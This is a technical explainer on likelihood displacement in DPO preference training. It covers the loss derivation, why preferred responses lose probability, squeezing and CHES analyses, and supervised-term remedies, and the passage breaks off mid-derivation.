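# Keeping preference training from shifting probability to unseen responses: supervised terms, DPO-P and total-probability penalties

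## Background: what DPO trains on and what its loss leaves open

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains a language model on comparisons. For each prompt, a person or another model has picked the better of two responses, and training adjusts the language model's probabilities to agree with the picks. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) proposed it as a simpler alternative to reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which developers first fit a separate reward model to the comparisons and then train the language model to produce responses that the reward model scores highly. Developers still widely use DPO and its variants, according to *Normalized Rewards for Preference Optimization* (Im, Danieli and colleagues, 2026).

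In many documented training runs, DPO lowers the probability of the preferred response as well as that of the rejected one. Because a model's probabilities add up to one, whatever these two responses lose must go to responses that nobody compared. Researchers have proposed several extra loss terms to prevent this. These terms are hard to understand without the DPO loss and, in particular, the step in its derivation that leaves the problem open.

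### Response probabilities and preference pairs

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given a prompt and the text so far, it outputs a probability for every token in its vocabulary as the next one. The probability of a whole response is the product of these:

π_θ(y | x) = π_θ(y_1 | x) × π_θ(y_2 | x, y_1) × … × π_θ(y_n | x, y_1, …, y_n−1)

Here x is the prompt, y is a response of n tokens, and θ stands for the model's parameters. The product shrinks quickly as responses get longer. A 200-token response whose tokens each have probability 0.8 has a probability of about 4 × 10^−20. Researchers therefore work with logarithms, which turn the product into a sum. The log-probability of that response is −44.6.

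Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains the model on example responses, one at a time. Its loss is −log π_θ(y | x), so lowering it raises the example's probability. Developers usually do some SFT before preference training. DPO then uses a frozen copy of the resulting model as the reference model, π_ref, and measures change against it. When no fine-tuned model was available, Rafailov and colleagues made one by fine-tuning on the preferred responses in the preference data.

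A preference pair consists of a prompt x, a preferred response y_w and a rejected response y_l. The model in training may generate the two responses, which human or AI raters then label, or the responses may come from a fixed dataset that other models produced. One dataset that Rafailov and colleagues used holds 170,000 dialogues between a person and an assistant, each ending in two candidate replies and a label. The label only ranks the two replies, so both may be good or both bad.

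### The derivation, and the step where Z(x) cancels

DPO starts from the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952. It assumes that each response has a hidden reward r(x, y) and that raters choose according to the gap between rewards:

P(y_w beats y_l) = exp r(x, y_w) / [exp r(x, y_w) + exp r(x, y_l)] = σ(r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l))

The function σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^−z) turns any number into a probability. If two responses have equal rewards, raters pick each one 50% of the time. They pick the higher-reward response 73% of the time when the gap is 1, and 95% of the time when it is 3. Raising both rewards by the same amount doesn't change the probability.

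RLHF then looks for the model that maximises

average of r(x, y) over the model's own responses − β KL(π_θ ‖ π_ref)

The KL divergence is the average of log [π_θ(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)] over the model's own responses. It is zero when the two models assign the same probabilities and grows as their probabilities diverge. β sets how heavily the objective penalizes this divergence.

This problem has an exact solution. Writing out the KL term and collecting the pieces turns the objective for one prompt into β log Z(x) − β KL(π_θ ‖ π_opt), where

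π_opt(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

Z(x) = sum over all responses y of π_ref(y | x) exp(r(x, y)/β)

The first term does not depend on π_θ, and the KL term is smallest when π_θ equals π_opt, so π_opt is the solution. It is the reference model reweighted towards high reward. The partition function Z(x) is the constant that makes the new probabilities add up to one. It sums over every possible response, so calculating it would take far too much computation.

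Rafailov and colleagues got around this by solving for the reward instead:

r(x, y) = β log [π_opt(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)] + β log Z(x)

The Bradley-Terry model needs only the difference between two such rewards, and both contain the same β log Z(x). Write Δ_w for the log-ratio of the preferred response, log [π_θ(y_w | x) / π_ref(y_w | x)], and Δ_l for that of the rejected one. With the model in training put in place of π_opt, the gap is

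βΔ_w + β log Z(x) − βΔ_l − β log Z(x) = β(Δ_w − Δ_l)

and the DPO loss for the pair is

L_DPO = −log σ(β(Δ_w − Δ_l))

The quantity Δ_w − Δ_l is the margin. Because Z(x) cancels, DPO training takes little compute and needs only four log-probabilities per pair. But Z(x) was also the only term that involved responses outside the pair, so without it the loss does not directly constrain their probabilities.

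### The loss fixes a margin, not a level

Adding the same constant c to log π_θ(y_w | x) and log π_θ(y_l | x) leaves the DPO loss unchanged, because c cancels in the margin: (Δ_w + c) − (Δ_l + c) = Δ_w − Δ_l. Guo, Li and Chen (2025) call this likelihood underdetermination in *Proximalized Preference Optimization for Diverse Feedback Types*.

Asadi, Han and colleagues (2025), in *C-3DPO*, make the same point by counting: training has two probabilities to set and the loss supplies one equation. Their worked case has β = 1 and reference probabilities of 0.02 and 0.01, with a target of ten to one odds that the preferred response wins. Any solution must then make the preferred response 20 times as probable as the rejected one. (The paper's second solution lists 0.001 and 0.0002, which is a ratio of 5. The table has the corrected figure.)

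| | Preferred | Rejected | All other responses | Δ_w | Δ_l | Margin | DPO loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.97 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.693 |
| Both rise | 0.4 | 0.02 | 0.58 | 3.00 | 0.69 | 2.30 | 0.095 |
| Both fall | 0.001 | 0.00005 | 0.99895 | −3.00 | −5.30 | 2.30 | 0.095 |

The last two rows have the same loss, even though both probabilities differ by a factor of 400. If the ratio stays at 20, the preferred response's probability can rise no higher than 20/21, because the two probabilities cannot sum to more than one, but both can fall arbitrarily close to zero.

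Rafailov and colleagues knew that comparisons determine rewards only up to a constant for each prompt, and they proved that in principle this does no harm. Among all the rewards that differ only by such a constant, exactly one can be written as β log(π/π_ref) with π a probability distribution. If two models' probabilities differed by the same factor on every response, that factor would have to be 1, because each model's probabilities sum to 1. This proof relies on comparing every possible response, but a preference dataset typically has only two per prompt. A model can divide both of their probabilities by 400 without changing the loss, as long as the probabilities of other responses rise to make up the difference.

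Guo and colleagues trace the problem to the same cause with a different argument. They split the DPO loss into a part that uses the labels and a part that keeps the model near the reference. The second part would determine the level of the probabilities if it were computed over all responses, but in practice it is computed only over labelled pairs, where it depends only on the margin.

### The gradient fades once the margin is large

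The gradient of the loss shows what one training step does:

∇L_DPO = −β σ(−β(Δ_w − Δ_l)) × [∇log π_θ(y_w | x) − ∇log π_θ(y_l | x)]

(The appendix to *Direct Preference Optimization* has the wrong sign on the argument of σ; the main text is correct.) Training moves against the gradient, so the bracket pushes the probability of the preferred response up and that of the rejected one down. Both pushes act on the same parameters, so a step can still lower the preferred response's probability, as the next section explains.

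The factor in front is a weight that depends only on the margin. It is 0.5 at the start of training, when the margin is zero. It falls to 0.09 when β times the margin reaches 2.3, as in the table, to 0.007 at 5, and to about 0.00005 at 10. With β = 0.1, a value of 5 means a margin of 50. A 200-token rejected response produces that margin if the probability of each token falls by only 22% and the preferred response's probability stays the same.

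The weight depends on the margin between the two responses, not on the preferred response's probability by itself. If the preferred response drops to a thousandth of its starting probability while the rejected response drops much further, the pair counts as learned, and Guo and colleagues point out that the loss offers no incentive to bring the preferred response back. The weight never quite reaches zero, because with a single hard label a larger margin always lowers the loss. In practice developers stop training early, and the loss does not determine how probable the preferred response is at that point.

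### The same loss from a weaker penalty

Asadi and colleagues give reason to doubt that the KL penalty in the original objective protects unseen responses, which do not appear in the loss. In a revision of their paper, whose final version is Asadi, Xu and colleagues (2026), *C2-DPO*, they change only one thing in the RLHF objective. They restrict the penalty to the responses to x that occur in the data, a set they write S_x.

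average of r(x, y) − β × sum over y in S_x of π_θ(y | x) log [π_θ(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)]

Drift on the pair still costs something. Drift anywhere else is free. At the optimum, each response in the data satisfies

log [π_θ(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)] = (r(x, y) + μ)/β − 1

where μ is a multiplier that enforces the sum to one and is the same for every response to the prompt. Subtract this equation for y_l from the one for y_w, and μ drops out just as Z(x) did. What remains is the same relation between rewards and log-ratios, and therefore exactly the DPO loss.

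The two objectives treat everything outside the data very differently. With no penalty there, any probability that the pair gives up goes to whichever unseen response has the highest reward, and every lower-rewarded unseen response ends at zero. Call that highest unseen reward r_max. The paper's Lemma 3.2 covers the case in which no response in the data has a reward above r_max. Each response in the data then ends at

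π_ref(y | x) × exp((r(x, y) − r_max)/β − 1)

which is at most 1/e, or 37%, of its reference probability. That bound applies to the preferred response as much as to the rejected one. The condition is not demanding, since for most prompts some response exists that is at least as good as the one the raters happened to see.

The two objectives can lead to very different probabilities for the pair from the table. If β is still 1, the reward gap is still 2.3, and all unseen responses are exactly as good as the preferred one, then under the full KL penalty the preferred response ends at 0.0202, barely changed, and the rejected one at 0.0010. Under the penalty on S_x alone, they end at 0.0074 and 0.00037. The ratio is 20 and the DPO loss is 0.095 in both cases.

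The lemma shows that deriving DPO from a KL-penalised objective does not guarantee any particular level of probability for preferred responses, because an objective that is indifferent to unseen responses leads to the same loss. It does not predict that DPO will leave preferred responses at 37% of their starting probability, since a DPO run has no rewards for unseen responses and follows a gradient from a particular starting point instead of jumping to an optimum. Kong and colleagues (2025), in *Common Learning Constraints Alter Interpretations of Direct Preference Optimization*, raise a separate doubt about the derivation, arguing that the equivalence with RLHF may no longer be clear under the constraints of real training.

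### Unseen responses and likelihood displacement

An unseen response is any response to a prompt that does not appear in the preference data for that prompt. This enormous set includes close paraphrases of the preferred response, better answers than either response in the pair, harmful responses and gibberish.

Likelihood displacement is a fall in the preferred response's probability while the preference loss improves. *Unintentional Unalignment* (Razin, Malladi and colleagues, 2024) introduced the term and defines it for both a single pair and a dataset. Displacement occurs across a dataset when the average log-probability of the preferred responses is lower after training than before, so individual pairs can suffer displacement even when the dataset as a whole does not. The paper calls displacement benign when the responses that gain probability are as preferable as y_w, and catastrophic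 when they are substantially worse.

For a single pair, displacement always moves probability to unseen responses. If the margin has grown and the preferred response has become less likely, the rejected one must have become less likely too, and by a larger factor. Im and colleagues illustrate this with a model that has three possible responses: A with probability 0.4, and B and C with 0.3 each. In the only comparison, B beats A. Suppose that training leaves B at 0.20 and A at 0.05. C, which no rater saw, then has 0.75. Putting B at 0.56 and A at 0.14 would give the same margin but leave C at 0.3.

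The reverse does not hold, because C can grow without displacement. Suppose the preferred response, B, rises from 0.3 to 0.35 while A falls from 0.4 to 0.05. B has gained, so there is no displacement, but C has doubled from 0.3 to 0.6. Someone who monitors only the preferred response would miss this increase.

A supervised term adds the SFT loss on the preferred response, which pushes that response's probability up throughout training. DPO-Positive (DPO-P) adds a penalty only when that probability is below its value under the reference model. A total-probability penalty discourages changes in the combined probability of the two responses, or in a proxy for it, so that probability taken from the rejected response goes to the preferred one rather than to unseen responses.

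## Why both responses lose probability and what gains it

The DPO loss allows both responses in a pair to lose probability, and in practice they often do. *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences* (2026) cites eleven papers on the effect. Whether it happens to a particular pair depends on how strongly the model's parameters link the two responses.

Consider one very small training step on one pair. It changes the log-probability of the preferred response at the rate

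g × [‖∇log π_θ(y_w | x)‖² − ∇log π_θ(y_w | x) · ∇log π_θ(y_l | x)]

where g = βσ(−β(Δ_w − Δ_l)) is the weight from the previous section. The squared length is the effect of pushing the preferred response up. The dot product is the side effect of pushing the rejected response down. The preferred response loses probability when the dot product is larger, which requires two gradients that point in similar directions, with the rejected response's gradient the longer one. The margin grows either way, so the loss keeps improving.

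This condition becomes easier to meet as training succeeds. A preferred token at probability 0.99 has little left to gain, so its gradient is small, while an improbable rejected token has a large one. A preferred response can therefore rise in probability early in training and fall later. Yan, Miao and colleagues (2024) produced this pattern in *3D-Properties*, using a three-layer network with four prompts and ten possible responses, two of which never appeared in the preference data. The preferred responses gained probability at first and then lost it, and the two unseen responses gained probability.

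Yan and colleagues attribute the reversal to the loss's derivatives with respect to the two responses' probabilities. As the rejected response's probability approaches zero, the derivative with respect to it grows without limit, while the derivative with respect to the preferred response's probability vanishes. This argument depends on the choice of variable, because the derivatives with respect to the two log-probabilities are always equal in size. The imbalance that matters is between the two responses' gradients with respect to the model's parameters.

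### The direction from the rejected token to the preferred one

A language model turns the prompt into a vector h, the hidden embedding. Each token z in the vocabulary also has a vector W_z, its unembedding. The last layer computes the dot product W_z · h, which is the token's logit, or score. The softmax function then turns the logits into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the sum of the exponentials.

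Razin and colleagues analysed a pair whose responses are one token long. They treat h and the unembeddings as the trainable parameters, leave out the network that produces h, and assume very small steps. Write W_w and W_l for the unembeddings of the preferred and rejected tokens. To widen the margin, training moves h in the direction W_w − W_l. This changes every other token's logit too, by an amount that depends on how well its unembedding aligns with that direction. Their Theorem 2 states the result for any token z outside the pair:

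d/dt log π(z | x) = g × [W_z · (W_w − W_l) + c]

The term c is the same for all these tokens, so the tokens best aligned with W_w − W_l gain the most, even if they don't resemble the preferred token.

Theorem 1 covers the preferred token itself:

d/dt log π(y_w | x) = g × [m − (1 − π_w + π_l) W_w · W_l − sum over other tokens z of π(z | x) W_z · (W_w − W_l)]

Here π_w and π_l are the current probabilities of the two tokens, and m is a non-negative term built from the squared lengths of W_w, W_l and h. The total can be negative if the preferred and rejected tokens have similar unembeddings, or if other probable tokens have unembeddings that align with W_w − W_l.

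An invented example with three tokens illustrates both. The preferred token is "No" and the rejected token is "Never". The first coordinate of each vector represents disagreement, h is (0.25, 1.25), and W_w − W_l is (−2, 2).

| Token | Unembedding | Probability | W_z · (W_w − W_l) | Rate of change of log-probability, divided by g |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | (4, 2) | 0.787 | −4 | −0.3 |
| Never | (6, 0) | 0.107 | −12 | −11.6 |
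| Yes | (−4, 2) | 0.107 | 12 | +14.0 |

"Never" expresses stronger disagreement than "No", so the direction from "Never" to "No" points towards agreement. "Yes" gains probability, and "No" loses a little even though it is the preferred token.

Razin and colleagues split W_w − W_l in real models into a part along W_w and a part perpendicular to it. With "No" preferred over "Never", the parts had lengths of 1.62 and 2.26 in OLMo-1B, and 0.16 and 3.14 in Gemma-2B. The perpendicular part was longer in all six combinations of model and token pair they measured. Tokens with unrelated or opposite meanings can therefore gain probability, though the lengths alone are not enough to predict which ones will.

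### Training on one prompt with one-token responses

Razin and colleagues tested the theory in its simplest setting, using prompts that present a statement and ask whether the model would say it. They first ran supervised fine-tuning for one pass over 1,000 such prompts. They then ran DPO for 100 steps on a single prompt, with β = 0.1, and repeated this with ten randomly chosen prompts for each pair of tokens. They dropped every run in which the loss rose at any step, so unstable training cannot explain the results.

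| Model | Preferred over rejected | Largest fall in the preferred token | Gaining tokens with a similar meaning | Gaining tokens with a different meaning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-1B | Yes over No | 0.96 to 0.27 | variants of Yes | none listed |
| OLMo-1B | No over Never | 0.85 to 0.01 | variants of No | Yes and its variants |
| Gemma-2B | Yes over No | 0.99 to 0.77 | variants of Yes | none listed |
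| Gemma-2B | No over Never | 0.65 to 0.44 | variants of No | yes, Yeah |
| Llama-3-8B | Yes over No | 0.99 to 0.03 | variants of Yes | none listed |
| Llama-3-8B | Sure over Yes | 0.98 to 0.39 | variants of Sure | Maybe, No, Never |

The variants differ from the original only in capitalisation or a leading space, but the model treats them as separate tokens.

Each figure is the largest drop between any two steps of a run, averaged over runs, so it can start from a peak in the middle of training. The paper's appendix lists the tokens that had gained most since the start of DPO. After 100 steps, the preferred token was still well above its starting probability in four of the six rows. In Gemma-2B, for example, "No" was up by 0.84 on average. By the start-to-finish definition of likelihood displacement, those four rows show a temporary or partial reversal. The preferred token's probability fell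 to nearly zero only in OLMo-1B with "No" over "Never" and in Llama-3-8B with "Yes" over "No".

The appendix also shows that the best-known effect, the rise of "Yes" in OLMo-1B when the preferred token was "No", was short-lived. "Yes" gained 0.40 in probability on average in the first five steps. By step 25, however, the main gainer was "no" with a leading space, up by 0.90, and by step 100 "no" and "No", each with a leading space, had gained 0.40 and 0.44. Most of the probability therefore ended up on other spellings of the preferred answer.

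### Longer responses and the CHES score

In a longer response, the model predicts each token from a separate hidden embedding, which represents the prompt and the tokens so far. Lowering the probability of the rejected response's tokens changes the unembeddings, which the model also uses to predict the preferred response. The more the hidden embeddings of the two responses align, the more this change also lowers the preferred response's probability.

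Razin and colleagues derive the exact contribution as a weighted sum of dot products between hidden embeddings. The weights lie between −2 and 2 and depend on the model's predictions. On average, over 69% of them were positive in the three models and two datasets that the researchers checked. Setting every weight to 1 gives the centered hidden embedding similarity (CHES) score:

CHES(y_w, y_l) = H_w · H_l − ‖H_w‖²

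H_w is the sum of the hidden embeddings from which the model predicts the preferred response's tokens, and H_l is the same sum for the rejected response. A higher score predicts a larger fall in the preferred response's probability. The formula has the same structure as the condition at the start of this section, in which the preferred response loses probability when its overlap with the rejected response exceeds its own squared length. Scoring a dataset takes one pass through the model and no training.

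To test the score, the researchers ranked preference pairs from UltraFeedback, a dataset of general instructions and responses, by CHES. They took five subsets of 512 pairs, centred on the 0th, 25th, 50th, 75th and 100th percentiles, and trained a fresh copy of the model on each for one epoch. Subsets with higher CHES scores always showed more displacement. Preferred responses lost log-probability in the high-scoring subsets and gained it in the low-scoring ones. The same held for a second dataset, AlpacaFarm.

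In the same test, two other rankings did not predict displacement. One used edit distance, the number of token changes needed to turn one response into the other, adjusted for length. The other used the dot product of the two responses' final hidden embeddings. With both rankings, the preferred responses gained log-probability in almost every subset, and the few decreases were small.

Response length may confound this test. Hidden embeddings of different responses nearly always have positive dot products (over 99% of the time for Llama-3-8B on UltraFeedback), so a longer rejected response raises the CHES score by adding positive terms. One of Llama-3-8B's lowest-scoring pairs has a preferred response of 508 tokens and a rejected one of 16. The researchers did not compare CHES with a ranking by length difference, so the subset test cannot separate how much of the score's accuracy comes from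 similarity and how much from length. Length does not affect the single-token results. To filter data, the researchers use a length-normalised version of CHES, which replaces the sums H_w and H_l with averages.

Training on other prompts in the dataset can also lower the probability of a preferred response. This can happen when one pair prefers a token that another rejects. Razin and colleagues prove that it can also happen without this conflict, because training on another prompt moves some probability towards that prompt's preferred token. *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) reports related interference between pairs with similar meanings, which it calls semantic spillover, and suggests that this may cause displacement.

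### The squeezing effect

Ren and Sutherland (2024), in *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning*, first consider only the part of training that lowers the probability of the rejected response. They show that pushing down an already improbable token mainly raises the probability of the token the model ranks highest, which they call the squeezing effect.

It follows from the softmax function. Suppose that h stays fixed and a step of size s pushes token y down. The logits change as follows:

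logit of y: falls by s(1 − π_y)

logit of any other token i: rises by s π_i

Tokens that are already probable get the largest boost. The table applies steps of size 1 to a vocabulary of four tokens.

| | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the step | 0.700 | 0.200 | 0.090 | 0.010 |
| Push D down | 0.803 | 0.139 | 0.056 | 0.002 |
| Push A down | 0.595 | 0.280 | 0.113 | 0.012 |
| Push D down and C up | 0.610 | 0.174 | 0.213 | 0.003 |

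Pushing D down frees less than 0.01 of probability, yet A gains 0.10. The rest of A's gain comes from B and C, although neither was rejected. Pushing A down instead raises the probability of every other token.

In off-policy training, which uses a fixed dataset from other sources, the rejected response is often improbable under the model being trained, like D. In on-policy training, which uses responses the model generated itself, the rejected response is usually fairly probable, like A. Ren and Sutherland offer this as one reason why on-policy DPO often works better. *Learning Dynamics of VLM Finetuning* (2025) finds the same problem in models that handle images as well as text, and ties it to "easy negatives", rejected responses that the model already separates well from the preferred ones.

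The main objection to squeezing as a complete explanation is that DPO also pushes the preferred response up. In the last row of the table, C is the preferred token and both pushes act at the same position in the text, and C's probability more than doubles. Razin and colleagues prove that with one prompt, one-token responses and a fixed hidden embedding h, the preferred token can never lose probability. With one prompt and one-token responses, displacement can therefore occur only if h changes.

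Ren and Sutherland accept that the two pushes cancel when the preceding text is identical, but argue that squeezing still dominates when the preceding text differs. Two long responses share their preceding text only until they first diverge, so the pushes do not fully cancel in most real pairs. Ren and Sutherland leave a full analysis of how the pushes interact after the responses diverge to future work.

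Their experiments fit this account. They trained Pythia and Qwen1.5 models with between 410 million and 2.8 billion parameters and tracked several kinds of response to 500 prompts. At each position in the preferred response, they recorded the log-probability of the token the model ranked highest. The sum of these values rose from −113 to −63 over eight epochs of DPO, while the other responses they tracked became less probable. ChatGPT's paraphrases of the preferred response lost probability faster than the preferred response did.

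The rise to −63 shows that the model's predictions became more concentrated on the tokens that were already most likely, which may not form a good answer together. It does not measure a change in the probability of any single response, because the model always had the preferred response's earlier tokens as context. Ren and Sutherland suggest that this concentration could explain why some models start to repeat phrases.

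They also tested the mechanism by adding the rejected responses to the supervised fine-tuning data, so that these were no longer improbable when DPO began. Other responses then lost probability more slowly, and the highest-ranked tokens gained less. After four epochs of DPO, replies from the model trained this way won 69% of comparisons against the standard pipeline's with GPT-3.5-Turbo as the judge, and 60% with Claude 3 Haiku.

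### Capacity, edit distance and the supervised phase

*LeanPO* (2025) lists three other causes that researchers have proposed: too little model capacity to widen the margin and keep probabilities up at the same time, conflicting gradients from different training samples, and a poor starting point after supervised fine-tuning.

The single-token experiments show that the preferred response can lose probability without limited model capacity, conflict between training samples, or an initial supervised phase. Llama-3-8B has eight billion parameters and had only one prompt to learn, with one-token responses, yet the probability of the preferred token, "Yes", fell from 0.99 to 0.03. Razin and colleagues then repeated the experiment without the supervised phase. The preferred token's probability still fell in every combination, including from 0.94 to 0.10 for "Yes" in Llama-3-8B.

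Some of these factors can still make displacement worse. Additional training samples can lower a preferred response's probability, as the spillover results suggest. The evidence on the supervised phase is mixed. For OLMo-1B trained to prefer "No" over "Never", the largest fall in probability was 0.84 with that phase and 0.13 without it, but for Gemma-2B trained to prefer "Yes" over "No", it was 0.22 with the phase and 0.58 without it. Ren and Sutherland compared zero, one and ten epochs of supervised training before DPO and found that probability fell faster during DPO after longer supervised training. They attribute this to supervised training concentrating the model's predictions and making rejected responses even less probable.

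The single-token result cannot show how edit distance affects displacement, because one-token responses share no text. The paper that introduced DPO-P showed in controlled settings that pairs differing in only a few tokens can cause displacement. The 512-pair subsets show that edit distance predicts displacement poorly in ordinary data, where two responses can share few words and still produce similar hidden embeddings. More recent work, such as *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* (2026), also links displacement to similarity in the model's representations.

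### Benign and catastrophic displacement

A fall in the preferred response's probability needs a remedy only if worse responses gain. In Llama-3-8B, almost all the probability lost by "Yes" went to "yes", with or without a leading space. This displacement is benign, although a graph of the preferred response's log-probability would look alarming.

The harm from displacement depends largely on how many answers are acceptable. A request for a workout plan has many good answers, so probability that leaves the preferred one may well go to another good one. Razin and colleagues note that DPO has improved general instruction following, and infer that displacement there may often be benign and need no mitigation. A maths problem has few correct answers, so almost any displacement is catastrophic, which is how they interpret earlier reports that DPO lowered scores on maths and reasoning benchmarks.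 Safety training carries a similar risk. Their refusal experiment, described in a later section, shows that when both responses in a pair are refusals, the probability they lose can go to harmful answers.

It is hard to predict which kind of displacement a training run will produce. Razin and colleagues derived a formula for how the probability of any long response changes, but it contains coefficients whose signs they could not characterise in general. As a rough guide for off-policy data, the squeezing effect suggests that the responses the model already favoured before DPO are likely to gain probability. Displacement is less worrying if those responses are good, but it works against training that was meant to replace them.

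Weakening the push on rejected responses may also make a model generalise less well. *Understanding Negative Learning in Large Language Model Fine-tuning* (2025) separated the effects of DPO's push on preferred and rejected responses. The push on rejected responses influenced out-of-distribution behaviour later in training, and may contribute to DPO's advantage over supervised fine-tuning in generalising. A developer who sees only benign displacement could lose some of that advantage by suppressing the displacement.

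The most direct check is to sample responses from the trained model and judge them. The choice of checkpoint matters, because displacement can shift probability to different responses as training proceeds. In the OLMo-1B runs that trained the model to prefer "No" to "Never", "Yes" was gaining probability after five steps, and "no" was gaining after 25.

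## Adding a supervised loss on the preferred response

If DPO can lower the probability of a preferred response, an obvious remedy is to add a loss that falls only when that probability rises. The ordinary supervised fine-tuning loss does this. Developers add it to the DPO loss with a weight λ:

L = L_DPO − λ log π_θ(y_w | x)

Researchers call the added loss the supervised term, the SFT term or the NLL (negative log-likelihood) term. In *Provably Mitigating Overoptimization in RLHF*, Liu, Lu and colleagues (2024) note that DPO already computes the log-probability of the preferred response, so the term requires no extra computation.

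The formula for the supervised loss contains neither the reference model nor any unseen response, so the loss can affect unseen responses only indirectly, by changing the probability of the preferred one.

### A push that does not fade

With g = βσ(−β(Δ_w − Δ_l)) as before, the gradient of the combined loss is

∇L = −(g + λ) ∇log π_θ(y_w | x) + g ∇log π_θ(y_l | x)

DPO alone pushes the preferred response's log-probability up and the rejected response's down with the same weight, g. The supervised term adds λ to the upward push only. As training succeeds and the margin grows, g shrinks but λ stays fixed, so the supervised term makes up a larger share of the upward push. The table uses β = 0.1 and λ = 0.01.

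| β × margin | Weight pushing the preferred response up | Weight pushing the rejected response down |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.0600 | 0.0500 |
| 2.3 | 0.0191 | 0.0091 |
| 5 | 0.0107 | 0.0007 |
| 10 | 0.0100 | 0.000005 |

By the last row, training on this pair amounts to supervised fine-tuning on the preferred response.

Yan and colleagues did the same calculation using derivatives with respect to the probabilities themselves. With the supervised term, the derivative with respect to the preferred response's probability π_w tends to −λ/π_w instead of zero as the rejected response's probability approaches zero, so training can still raise π_w. (Their combined loss has the wrong sign on the supervised term, but the gradient they print is correct.) Unlike their argument about plain DPO, this one doesn't depend on the choice of variable, since the derivative with respect to log π_w is −(g + λ), which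 tends to −λ.

The supervised term also favors a high probability for the preferred response, which the DPO loss alone does not. The first table in this report compared two models with the same DPO loss of 0.095, one that gave the preferred response a probability of 0.4 and one that gave it 0.001. With λ = 0.01, their combined losses are 0.104 and 0.164. Among models with the same margin, the combined loss is lowest for the one that makes the preferred response most probable. If nothing else constrained the model, minimizing the combined loss would give the preferred response a probability of 1 and every other response a probability of 0.

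### How large the weight must be

A persistent upward push does not guarantee that the preferred response rises, because the downward push on the rejected response still has its side effect. In Appendix E of their paper, Razin and colleagues work out the net result for a single pair whose responses start with different tokens. Write G_w and G_l for the gradients of the two log-probabilities. In the limit of very small steps,

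d/dt log π_θ(y_w | x) = g × [‖G_w‖² − G_w · G_l] + λ‖G_w‖²

The first part is what DPO does alone, and the second part is never negative. Setting the total above zero gives the condition for avoiding displacement at that moment:

λ > g × [(G_w · G_l)/‖G_w‖² − 1]

For example, if the overlap G_w · G_l is three times ‖G_w‖², λ must be more than twice g. With β = 0.1, g starts at 0.05, so λ must initially exceed 0.1. This minimum falls as the margin grows, because g shrinks.

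The condition can also become harder to meet when the preferred response is already very probable, because G_w is then short. The supervised push shrinks with the square of G_w's length, while the harmful overlap shrinks only in proportion to the length. The supervised term is therefore weakest when the preferred response is nearly certain, and a fixed λ may let its probability fall somewhat before the term is strong enough to stop it.

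The three-token example from the previous section shows the supervised loss's other effects. "No" is preferred, "Never" is rejected and "Yes" is unseen. The trainable parameters are the token vectors and the hidden embedding. The two columns give each term's contribution to the rate of change of the log-probability.

| Token | Probability | From DPO, divided by g | From the supervised term, divided by λ |
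|---|---|---|---|
| No | 0.787 | −0.3 | +0.6 |
| Never | 0.107 | −11.6 | +0.9 |
| Yes | 0.107 | +14.0 | −5.1 |

The preferred response, "No", stops losing probability once λ exceeds 0.59g. "Yes", an unseen response with the opposite meaning, stops gaining probability only when λ exceeds 2.8g. At the start of training with β = 0.1, these thresholds are about 0.03 and 0.14. For λ between them, both responses gain probability, and over most of that range the log-probability of "Yes" rises faster. In this example, a developer who increased λ only until the log-probability of "No" stopped falling would stop too early, because "Yes" would still be gaining probability.

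The supervised term also raises "Never", the rejected token. Its vector is similar to that of "No", so a step that moves the hidden embedding towards "No" raises both. DPO's downward push on "Never" is far stronger at this point, but it fades, while the supervised term's upward push does not.

### Which responses lose probability

To separate the term's own effect from effects of similarity between responses, suppose that every response has an independent logit that training can adjust freely. A small supervised step of size s then changes the logits as follows:

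logit of the preferred response: rises by sλ(1 − π_w)

logit of any other response y: falls by sλπ_y

The supervised loss pushes down each of the other responses in proportion to that response's current probability. The push doesn't depend on whether the response is rejected or unseen, good or bad, or whether it has gained or lost probability since training began.

The probabilities change less evenly than the logits because the softmax renormalises all the probabilities together. An example is one supervised step with sλ = 1 on the four-token vocabulary from the previous section, with C as the preferred token.

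| | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the step | 0.700 | 0.200 | 0.090 | 0.010 |
| After the supervised step | 0.467 | 0.220 | 0.300 | 0.013 |

A pays for everything. B and D gain slightly, although their logits fell, because A's logit fell so much further. The exact rate of change for any response other than the preferred one is

d/dt log π_y = −λ × [π_w + π_y − (sum of all squared probabilities)]

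When one other response has most of the probability, the sum of squares is large, and the less probable responses can gain probability for a while. Once the preferred response has at least half of the probability, the bracket is positive for every other response, so they all lose probability. The preferred response always gains, so the combined probability of the others always falls.

This explains why the term can counter displacement but does not preserve the model's behaviour on unseen responses. If DPO has pushed probability into one bad unseen response, the term pushes that response down the most. But it pushes a good unseen response with the same probability down just as much, even if that response has always been probable. The term would also change a model that matched the reference exactly, because it would still raise the preferred response's logit by sλ(1 − π_w).

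Real models share parameters between responses, so close paraphrases of the preferred response usually gain probability along with it, much as "Never" gained with "No". The independent-logit calculation therefore doesn't reliably predict what happens to any one paraphrase, but the supervised loss still pulls probability towards the preferred response and whatever the model represents similarly.

### Deriving the term from an adversarial reward

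Earlier papers had added supervised terms to preference losses without explaining why they should improve the model. Liu and colleagues derived such a term from a theory of overoptimisation, which occurs when training maximises a learned reward so hard that it exploits the reward's errors. Those errors are largest for responses unlike any in the data, so a model can learn to favour responses that the learned reward overrates and people dislike.

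Their remedy is to score each candidate model by the least favourable reward function that still fits the comparisons reasonably well. For a model π, the score is the minimum, over all reward functions r in some class, of

η × {average of [r(x, y) − r(x, y_base)] − β KL(π ‖ π_ref)} + L_pref(r)

Here y is sampled from π, and y_base is sampled from a baseline distribution that the developer chooses. L_pref(r) is the average of −log σ(r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l)) over the dataset, so it measures how badly r explains the comparisons. η sets how much weight the minimisation puts on giving π's responses low rewards, compared with fitting the data. The objective includes a baseline because comparisons determine only the differences between rewards.

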